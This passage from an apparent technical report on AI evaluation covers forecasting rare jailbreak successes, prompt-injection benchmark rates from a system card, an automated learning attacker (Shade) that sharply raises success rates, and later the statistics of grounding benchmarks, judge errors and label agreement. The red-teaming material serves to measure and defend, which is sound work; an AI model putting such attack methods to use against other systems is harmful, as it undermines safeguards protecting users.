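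Jones and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and the corresponding base models. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the top ten, was off by a factor of 250.

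The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so its forecasts tended to be cautious.

It did much better in a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted those containing a keyword for the substance, though a response can contain the keyword without being useful to an attacker.

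Ten queries are a small basis for a forecast, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result can change with the test set. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they did not check any deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test.

### One, ten and fifteen attempts

Developers can avoid extrapolation for small numbers of attempts by publishing the measured rates. Of the four developers in VentureBeat's comparison, only Anthropic did so.

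Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) gives attack success rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The benchmark, by Gray Swan, has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favoring those that worked on several models. Fable 5.1 used extended thinking and had no protections specific to prompt injection. Its usual blocking classifiers were active and sent 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

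The card also reports four successes in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself and one in the 1,653 that went to the older model. All three rates therefore come from five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If each attempt has a fixed 0.07% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.7% in ten attempts and 1.05% in 15, so the two later figures add almost no information to the first. The 95% Wilson interval for the one-attempt rate is roughly 0.03% to 0.16%, and it should be wider if the runs are related.

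The benchmark also changes between releases. Schneier on Security reported Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts as 2.0% in July, but it is 4.8% in Anthropic's September card. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results and began including answers from the older models. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the earlier 2.0% would therefore understate the improvement over Opus 5.

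### Attackers that learn

The Beta model and the tail forecast both assume that later attempts are no better than earlier ones. An attacker who learns from failures breaks that assumption. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 9.5%. If the chance per attempt starts at 0.1% but doubles after every 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 46%, even though the first 20 attempts have the same chance of success in both cases.

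Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. Without extra protection against prompt injection, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. A second version of Shade, with longer and more varied training, raised these figures to 56.87% and 38 scenarios. Extrapolating from the first version's results could not have predicted the 56.87%, because the increase came from a better attacker, not from more attempts.

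These rates describe a system of several models. In both tests, every success against Fable 5.1 came from a request that a classifier had routed to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also considers the test conditions unusually favorable to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact target and risk being detected when they try repeatedly. With Anthropic's prompt-injection detectors switched on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

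## FACTS Grounding: scoring whether an answer is supported by its document

Grounding tests need a judge but no attacker, and the judge's mistakes distort a grounding score just as they distort a bypass rate. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark Google DeepMind (2024) launched in December 2024, measures how often a model's long answer about a document is fully supported by that document. Its developers published enough about their judges for outsiders to estimate the distortion.

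### From document to score

Each of the 1,719 prompts contains a document from the web, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000, and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. One prompt, for example, supplies a study of pregnancy after the age of 40 and asks for a summary of the complications it examined. The prompt writers avoided anything that required creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*).

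Half of the prompts are public. Kaggle, Google's data science competition platform, keeps the other half private and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

The current version scores a model in four steps:

1. The model answers each prompt.
2. Two judge models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, separately decide whether the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.
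3. The same two models check whether the answer deals with the request. If it is too evasive, it counts as a failure even if it is fully grounded.
4. Each judge's score is the share of answers that pass, and the final score is the average of the two.

With n answers, let g_ij be 1 if judge j considers answer i grounded, and let e_i be 0 if answer i is disqualified and 1 otherwise. The score is then

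$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i\,(g_{i1}+g_{i2})$$

An answer that only one judge passes therefore counts as half a success.

An answer is ungrounded if the model adds a fact from its training that isn't in the document, even if the fact is correct. Greetings and opinions don't need support.

### One unsupported claim in twenty

The instructions for two of the original judges included a worked example in which the document says that apples are red and bananas are yellow. The answer says that apples are red, that bananas are green, and that bananas are cheaper than apples, then tells the reader to enjoy their fruit. The document supports the first claim, contradicts the second and doesn't mention the third, while the last sentence needs no support. A claim-level measure would score this answer 33%, because one of its three claims is supported, but FACTS Grounding gives it zero.

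Other evaluations commonly score individual claims. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for long answers, in which software splits the answer into small claims and checks each against web documents.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. If an answer contains 20 claims and each is supported with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are supported is

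$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

So a model that gets 98% of its claims right would pass on only 67% of its answers. The table below gives the pass rate for other cases under the same assumption.

| Share of claims supported | 10 claims per answer | 20 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% |

Twenty claims is a realistic number for a long answer. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a collection of long answers by four models, averaging 31 sentences per answer.

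Real errors may cluster, because a model that misreads a table can get several claims wrong at once. With 20 claims per answer and 2% of all claims unsupported, the pass rate can be anywhere from 60%, if no answer has more than one unsupported claim, to 98%, if the unsupported claims are all in answers where every claim is unsupported. If errors are independent, the pass rate is near the bottom of that range.

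All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when the reader will act on an answer without checking it. A tenant who gets 19 correct statements about a lease and one invented deadline may still miss the real deadline. This scoring also means the tester doesn't have to count claims, which is hard to do consistently. Under the claim-checking instructions in *RankJudge* (2026), for example, the checker lists one to five claims per turn, leaves out most negative statements, and accepts reasonable inferences as grounded. Another tester could split the same answer into 15 claims and get a different percentage.

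The disadvantage is that the score depends on length. Two models with equally reliable claims will get different scores if one writes longer answers.

### Why evasive answers have to fail

A model can exploit a grounding score by writing very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's third-quarter revenue fell. A model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report supports that answer, so it is grounded, but it gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

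Suppose a model fully answers half the prompts, and 67% of those answers pass. It gives vague but grounded answers to the rest. Without disqualification, it would score about 83%, compared with 67% for a model that fully answered every prompt with the same accuracy. If the judges disqualify all the vague answers, its score falls to about 33%.

The filter in version 1 caught few ineligible answers. Three judges compared each answer with a baseline answer, and the filter disqualified an answer only if all three found major problems with how it followed the request. When Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges separately on 450 labelled answers, the judges missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the ineligible ones. (The paper doesn't specify which class its error rates treat as positive, but on the opposite reading the judges would have rejected most good answers, and they disqualified very few.) Since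 all three had to agree, the filter could catch at most 19% of the ineligible answers in that set. The developers made it lenient deliberately, to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding.

Disqualification lowered the nine models' average scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

The filter also doesn't exclude answers that are brief but adequate. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, cutting an answer from 20 claims to five raises its chance of passing from 67% to 90%, even though the model is no more reliable.

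### Version 2: the same prompts, new judges

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced version 2, which kept the prompts but replaced the three original judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with the current two. It also made small changes to the judges' instructions. The table below gives eight of the paper's 15 results, with the published 95% intervals.

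| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% ± 3.0 |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 was almost 20 points below GPT-5.

Scores fell sharply from version 1 to version 2 of the benchmark. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a list of published results, gives 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These appear to be version 1 scores, since the preview came out six months before version 2. If so, the two models scored about 14 and 15 points lower on version 2. The prompts were the same, so most of the fall must come from changes in the scoring, although the preview and the later Gemini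 2.5 Pro may also differ a little.

As of March 25, 2026, GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Whether that score can be compared with another published one depends on which version of the benchmark each used. *Thomson* (2026), a paper from August, still describes the benchmark as having three judges, which matches version 1.

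### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels on 320 answers. They published each judge's precision and recall, from which we can work out how many ungrounded answers it passed. The printed ratio of grounded to ungrounded answers, 79:19, doesn't add up to 100, but the other figures fit 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers exactly.

A positive here is a grounded answer. GPT-5's recall was 72.62%, so it passed 183 of the 252 grounded answers. Its precision was 89.27%, so it passed 205 answers in total. The other 22 were ungrounded, which is 32% of the 68 ungrounded answers. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

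| Judge | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers passed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old instructions | 93% | 72% | 79% | 61.8 |
| GPT-5, revised instructions | 73% | 32% | 72% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised instructions | 83% | 51% | 76% | 65.3 |
| A judge that passes everything | 100% | 100% | 79% | 44.1 |

The two chosen judges are less accurate than a judge that passes everything, because almost four fifths of the answers were grounded. But that judge would give every model 100%, so accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing. Cheng and colleagues used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the two classes. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

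$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-5 had an F1 of 80.1 for grounded answers and 50.3 for ungrounded ones, an average of 65.2. It failed 46 of the 68 answers that the human labels marked as ungrounded, a recall of 68%. But it failed 115 answers in all, so its precision was only 40%, which means the human label disagreed with 60% of its failing verdicts.

The revised instructions made GPT-5 much stricter and helped it tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones. The gap between the shares of grounded and ungrounded answers it passed almost doubled, from 21 points to 40. The leading candidates were much closer to each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old instructions had a macro-F1 of 64.9, and with only 68 ungrounded answers, a difference of half a point means very little.

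All-or-nothing scoring magnifies judges' errors as well as models' errors. If fully grounded answers have 20 claims each and GPT-5 wrongly rejects 1.6% of claims, independently, it will fail 27% of those answers, the rate in the table. So GPT-5 may be quite good at checking single claims even though it wrongly fails this many answers.

### A score that can only run from 42% to 78%

The final score averages the two judges, so we can average their error rates too. Together they pass 78.0% of grounded answers and 41.9% of ungrounded ones. If a is the true share of a model's answers that are grounded, and these rates hold for that model, its expected score before disqualification is

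$$m=0.780\,a+0.419\,(1-a)$$

A model whose answers were all grounded would score 78%, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score 42%. Those scores are 36 points apart, so each point of difference between two models' scores corresponds to a difference of about 2.8 points in the share of their answers that are grounded.

GPT-5.2's score of 76.17%, at the top of the leaderboard, is within two points of the score expected from a perfectly grounded model, so it leaves less room for improvement than it appears to.

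It also explains much of the fall in scores from version 1. The three original judges passed an average of 89% of grounded answers in their own validation test, so a model whose answers were all grounded would have dropped 11 points, from 89% to 78%, when the judges changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash dropped 14 and 15 points.

If we ignore disqualification, the usual correction for judge error changes Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 74.2% to 90% and GPT-5.1's from 50.0% to 22%. It gives o3 and o4-mini impossible scores of −16% and −35%, because their published scores, 36.2% and 29.3%, are below the 42% expected from a model whose answers were all ungrounded.

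Disqualification is one possible reason, since it can only lower a score. Even if none of o3's answers were grounded, disqualification would have to cancel about 14% of its passing verdicts to bring 42% down to 36.2%, and 30% for o4-mini. If half of each model's answers were grounded, which seems more likely, the figures would be about 40% for o3 and 51% for o4-mini. These losses would be far larger than in version 1, where no model lost more than 2.9 points, but the newer judges may also be stricter about evasive answers. The version 2 paper doesn't report how the two eligibility verdicts combine or how many answers each model lost.

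The other possible reason is that the judges' error rates differ between models. A judge will probably catch an answer with ten unsupported claims more often than one with a single subtle error, so a model that makes blatant errors could score below 42%. Longer answers also draw more false alarms. On the same independence assumption, a perfectly grounded model would score almost five points lower with 25 claims per answer than with 20, which is about the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

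If the error rates are right, at least one of these two things must be happening, but we can't tell which from the published scores. The error rates are also uncertain. The 42% floor is estimated from 68 ungrounded answers, and its 95% interval is about 8 points either way if the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, or 12 if they tend to make the same ones. The true floor could be as low as 30% to 34%. That would be consistent with o3's score only if hardly any of its answers were grounded, and o4-mini's score would still be at or below that floor.

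The 320 answers may also differ from those on the leaderboard, which could matter a lot. The original three judges passed an average of 45% of the ungrounded answers in the version 1 validation set but 76% of those in the version 2 set, while their pass rate for grounded answers hardly changed. Some of the increase may come from the instructions, because version 1 used two sets of instructions and the later paper mentions only one. The version 2 answers may also have contained subtler errors. The human labels are open to dispute too, since people disagree about what a document supports.

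Version 1 included every model's scores before and after disqualification. The same figures for version 2 would show how much of the low scores comes from evasive answers, and a few hundred human labels for o3 and o4-mini would help test what explains the rest.

### What the printed intervals leave out

The published intervals are about as wide as the textbook formula gives for 1,719 prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formula gives plus or minus 2.1 points and the table lists 2.0. The intervals for Claude 4.5 Opus and o4-mini are wider, about what the formula would give for half as many prompts, and the paper doesn't explain why.

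These intervals account for the random choice of prompts and, since each answer is a random draw, some of the variation in the answers. They treat the judges' verdicts as correct. With the variance formula for corrected rates, again without disqualification, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval widens from plus or minus 2 points to plus or minus 11, around a corrected rate of 90%, even if the two judges' mistakes are unrelated. GPT-5.1's corrected rate is 22%, plus or minus 19 points. Almost all of the extra width comes from the small number of human labels.

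The intervals also don't reflect the choice of judges. In version 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69% of o1-preview's answers to the public prompts, while GPT-4o passed 50% of them. Jacovi and colleagues also found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, so they used judges from three companies. Version 2 uses two judges from two companies, and both are also ranked on the leaderboard. But favouritism towards a judge's own family can't be the main influence on the ranking, since o3 and o4-mini come from the same company as GPT-5.

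A product's grounding rate could also differ from these scores because FACTS Grounding gives the model the right document, while the housing office's assistant has to find it first.

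## Labelling unsupported answers: where the reference labels come from

The error rates of the FACTS judges came from comparing their verdicts with human labels on 320 answers, which assumes the labels were right. Every score for a judge or detector depends on reference labels like these. Such labels are hard to produce for long documents because an annotator may have to search dozens of pages to check whether a single detail is supported.

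Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, introduced TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 labelled answers. (Researchers often call an unsupported or false claim a hallucination.) Each item has a question, an answer by one of three models, and a source text that averages 9,300 characters. Annotators labelled each sentence of the answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, where supplementary means that it doesn't bear on the question. As in FACTS Grounding, one contradicted or unmentioned sentence makes the whole answer ungrounded. In the paper's worked example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg takes the dates and place from the source but adds that there were over 50,000 casualties. The answer is ungrounded because the source gives no casualty figure.

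By this rule, 1,123 answers were ungrounded. The 18 annotators found the task difficult. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, two who agreed should have been right at least 92% of the time, so annotators probably made some of the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues therefore collected two to six votes per item for the first third of the data and three for the rest, after dropping the weakest annotators. If each annotator is right 77% of the time, independently, a majority of three is right about 87% of the time. A perfect detector would then appear to be wrong on roughly one item in eight.

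### Kappa and rare errors

Where three people had voted independently, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46. Kappa compares the agreement between annotators with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

P_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as they did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa allows more than two.

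If the 0.46 refers to the final two-way labels, and 35% of answers were labelled ungrounded, two annotators would agree by chance on 0.35² + 0.65², or about 55%, of answers, and they actually agreed on about 75%. Chen and colleagues call a value of 0.46 fair to good, but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that such verbal scales are not universally accepted.

Kappa is hard to interpret when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 answers as unsupported, but never the same ones. They disagree on 40 answers and agree on the other 960:

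$$P_o=0.96,\qquad P_e=0.02^2+0.98^2=0.9608,\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.96-0.9608}{1-0.9608}\approx-0.02$$

If each had marked half of the answers and they had still agreed on 96%, kappa would have been 0.92. Kappa can be low despite high agreement in practice too. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, two annotators gave the same rating 78.6% of the time on one scale, but kappa was −0.11.

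Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) reports that Gwet rejects kappa's way of calculating chance agreement, while Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to show high reliability when the cases are nearly all alike. Gwet's alternative, AC1, is 0.96 for the two annotators above. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa, because it assumes a different model of chance. For these two annotators, kappa is arguably more informative than AC1, since they never agree on an error, but the raw counts of 20 marks each and none in common are clearer than either coefficient.

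Annotators can give high average ratings while showing almost no agreement beyond chance. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a production assistant for the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 responses from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the retrieved articles. The average was 4.78, but Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that also works for rating scales, was 0.01.

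Hussain and Nielbo attribute the alpha of 0.01 to a ceiling effect, and argue that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if almost every rating were the same. That isn't quite right, because alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so annotators who agreed on every response would get an alpha of 1 unless all the responses had the same rating. An alpha of 0.01 means the annotators agreed about which responses deserved lower ratings hardly more than chance would predict. Their averaged ratings may still contain some information, since they correlated at 0.59 with an automated judge's ratings.

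The average doesn't give an error rate either. A mean of 4.78 could come from 22% of ratings being 4 and the rest 5, or from 5.5% being 1 and the rest 5. On this scale, a 4 allows minor unsupported details, which would fail an answer in FACTS Grounding. Also, only 25 of the 100 responses were to real users' queries. The rest were to queries written by language models.

### Choosing answers that are likely to be wrong

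When errors are rare, annotators spend most of their time confirming good answers. Chen and colleagues avoided this by selecting answers that were likely to be wrong. They asked a large commercial model questions from five public datasets and kept the questions where its answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, here one written by a person. They then gave the same questions to two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

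Low overlap seems to indicate errors. Even within the selected range, 37% of answers scoring below 0.01 were ungrounded, compared with 20% of those scoring from 0.01 to 0.1. Chen and colleagues report that the selection raised the overall share of ungrounded answers to about 35%.

That share depends on how the answers were selected, so it doesn't measure the error rate in use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are ungrounded, and a filter keeps half of those and a tenth of the rest. It keeps 50 ungrounded answers and 90 grounded ones, so about 36% of the selected answers are ungrounded, although the true rate is 10%.

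The overall share of ungrounded answers, 35%, also depends on the mix of questions and models. Half of the answers to questions from DROP, a dataset that tests reasoning about paragraphs, were ungrounded, compared with 14% for questions about COVID. DROP supplied 42% of the answers, and weighting the five datasets equally would lower the overall share to 29%. Mixtral, which wrote more than half of the answers, had a rate of 43%, compared with 18% for the commercial model.

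### How the detectors did

The table below gives F1 scores on three collections, with ungrounded answers as the positives. A language model wrote the errors in HaluEval on request, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ occurred naturally. We calculated the last row for a detector that flags every answer.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
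| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on labelled answers | 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Errors written on request are much easier to detect, as the near-perfect 0.996 shows. On TRIVIA+, the simple prompted judge did best, even though Chen and colleagues set the other two detectors' thresholds on the test answers, which inflates those detectors' results. The models behind these detectors are now old, and newer ones may do better.

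The prompted judge caught 82% of the ungrounded answers, and 60% of its flags were right. Since 35% of the answers were ungrounded, its false-positive rate works out to about 29%. In a product where only 5% of answers were ungrounded, 13% of the same judge's flags would be right.

The share of ungrounded answers also complicates the paper's finding that every detector gets much worse with long sources. The prompted judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000. But the share of ungrounded answers fell too, from 40% to 28%, and that lowers F1 even if the detector is equally good. If the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates had stayed constant, its F1 would have dropped from 0.73 to 0.64, about as much as it actually did. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50, so that model probably does have trouble with long sources.

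### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Suppose a detector's true accuracy is A and a share e of the labels is wrong at random. The detector then appears right when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong:

$$A_{\text{measured}}=A(1-e)+(1-A)e$$

Chen and colleagues tested this by flipping 15% of the TRIVIA+ labels. The prompted judge has a true accuracy of 74.9%. With the flipped labels, the formula gives 67.4%, and they measured 66.4%. Random label errors also shrink the measured accuracy gap between two detectors, to 70% of its true size when e is 0.15.

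Labels from a language model can have the opposite effect, because the model may make the same mistakes as the detector. Chen and colleagues also scored the detectors against a model's labels, which were right 74.9% of the time. One detector, which used the prompted judge's instructions plus three worked examples, was 73.8% accurate by the human labels and 93.0% accurate by the model's labels. If its mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, the two would have agreed on only 62% of answers. The published figures imply that both were wrong on the same 22% of answers, all of which were counted as correct when the detector was scored against the model's labels.

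Noise in the training labels had much less effect. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.66 with clean labels to between 0.63 and 0.64 with four kinds of noisy labels, and a drop that small could be due to chance in a test of 645 answers.

### Correct but not in the reference

Consistent labels can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) audited automatic labels for answers to general-knowledge questions, which are usually judged on factual correctness rather than support by a document. Three models each answered 300 questions, and one annotator labelled all 900 answers. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa 0.808).

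This is much higher than the 0.46 for TRIVIA+, but the task was different. The annotators compared mostly short answers with short reference answers and could look facts up online. They marked an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or included a specific false detail. They accepted true additions, so the Gettysburg answer would pass if its casualty figure were correct.

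Many automatic methods instead check whether the reference supports everything in the answer. If the reference is just "Paris", almost any further detail counts as unsupported. Valjakka and colleagues gave language models instructions for each criterion and compared the results with the main annotator's labels. They also tested ROUGE and an entailment model, which checks whether the answer follows from the reference. The totals below combine their published counts for the three models.

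| Source of the label | Correct answers marked as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to check support | 381 | 4 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4, told to check correctness | 76 | 47 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to check support | 84 | 43 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to check correctness | 54 | 58 | 12% |
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 | 53% |
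| ROUGE | 63 | 195 | 29% |

Marking no answers as unsupported would disagree with the annotator on 45% of answers, and GPT-5.4's labels were little better. Changing the criterion removed about two thirds of GPT-5.4's disagreements. Claude Opus 4.7 was given the same instructions to check support but still mostly accepted true additions, so a more capable judge won't necessarily apply the criterion as written. The lowest disagreement rate, 12%, is close to the 10% between the two people.

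Most of GPT-5.4's 381 false alarms were probably right about support, because the reference didn't contain the extra details. They would count as correct in a grounding test, where labels based on factual correctness would be the wrong ones to use.

### Three judges of the same repairs

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (August 2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a detector on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, tried to repair the 916 it flagged, and used automatic judges to measure the improvement. Human annotators had marked unsupported content in 740 of the flagged answers. They had also marked it in 203 answers, about 11%, of those the detector did not flag, and the system left these 203 unchanged. The detector came from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable detector.

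The repairs either deleted unsupported claims, replaced them with text from the source, or rewrote them. Three language models then judged the results.

| Judge | Fall in ungrounded answers after deletion | Fall after rewriting | Clean originals marked ungrounded | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39.2 points | 28.4 points | 74% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 points | 20.9 points | 78% | 0.20 |
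| Gemma 2 27B | 4.3 points | 1.5 points | 98% | 0.03 |

Deletion helped most and rewriting least under all three judges, but their estimates of deletion's effect differed by a factor of nine. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Gemma marked almost everything as ungrounded both before and after repair, so its labels could hardly show an improvement.

Even the direction of the effect should be treated with some caution. Before any repair, Qwen marked 74% of the answers that annotators considered clean. If deletion had removed every unsupported claim and Qwen's false-positive rate had stayed the same, Qwen should still have marked about 74% of the repaired answers, but it marked 54%. Either the annotators had missed real errors that deletion removed, or Qwen marks shorter answers less often. The second explanation would make deletion look better than it is, since deletion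 removed more than a third of the text on average.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a judge's verdicts with human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's rate on a large set of answers and subtract its average error on a small random sample with human labels:

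$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)$$

Here f is the judge's verdict (1 for unsupported, 0 for supported), y is the human label, N is the size of the large set and n is the size of the labelled sample.

Suppose a judge marks 36% of 10,000 answers as unsupported. People label another 400 answers from the same traffic, and the judge scores those too:

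| | Judge: unsupported | Judge: supported |
|---|---|---|
| People: unsupported | 110 | 10 |
| People: supported | 30 | 250 |

On this sample, the judge marks 35% and people mark 30%, so the judge is 5 points too high. The corrected rate for the large set is 36 − 5, or 31%. Its variance is the variance of the judge's error divided by n, plus the variance of its verdicts divided by N:

$$\frac{0.10-0.05^2}{400}+\frac{0.36\times0.64}{10{,}000}\approx0.00027$$

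This gives a corrected estimate of 31%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.2 points. The human labels alone would give 30% plus or minus 4.5 points, and it would take about 790 of them to match the corrected estimate's precision. The judge's labels alone would give a biased estimate of 36% plus or minus 0.9 points.

The benefit disappears when unsupported answers are rare. Suppose only 2% of answers are unsupported, and the judge catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. With the same sample sizes, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.1 points, compared with 1.4 points for the human labels alone, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are unreliable. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*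 (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen) gives a best weight of about 0.13 here. This reduces the margin to 1.3 points, so the 10,000 automatic verdicts barely improve on the human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the correction based on true-positive and false-positive rates. But the method needs a labelled sample that represents the traffic. The TRIVIA+ labels would not work for an ordinary product, because they were selected to favour answers likely to be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method also assume the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer ones relax this.

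The correction can only bring the judge's rate into line with the rate the annotators would have found. If they overlook a third of the unsupported claims, the corrected rate will omit that third too, and its interval will not reflect the omission.

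## Legal research tools and news assistants: audits of retrieval-based products

FACTS Grounding and TRIVIA+ start from a known document, so a tester can compare each answer with the text the model received. An outside auditor of a finished product can check whether an answer is true and whether its linked sources support it, but usually has to infer which passages the model read.

### Correctness and support

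An answer can be true or false whether or not its sources support it. In the table below, the two correct examples are hypothetical answers from a study of legal research tools, and the two incorrect ones are real answers from a study of news assistants.

| | Cited source supports the claim | Cited source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right | The same claim, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |
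| Incorrect | In 2025, a bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 | US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", citing a White House page that gives fentanyl trafficking as the reason for the tariffs |

The vaccine answer would pass a grounding test, because its only fault is that the source is 19 years old. A test of factual accuracy would miss the faulty citation in the *Miranda* answer, which would get a lawyer into trouble if copied into a court filing.

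### Three legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its retrieval-based legal research software, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested those claims on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The results date from spring 2024, and the products have since changed.

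The researchers preregistered 202 questions, which means they filed them with a registry before running the test, so they couldn't select questions that had already produced errors. There were four types:

- 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the court or the date, for example because a later case overturned the rule
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
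- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights

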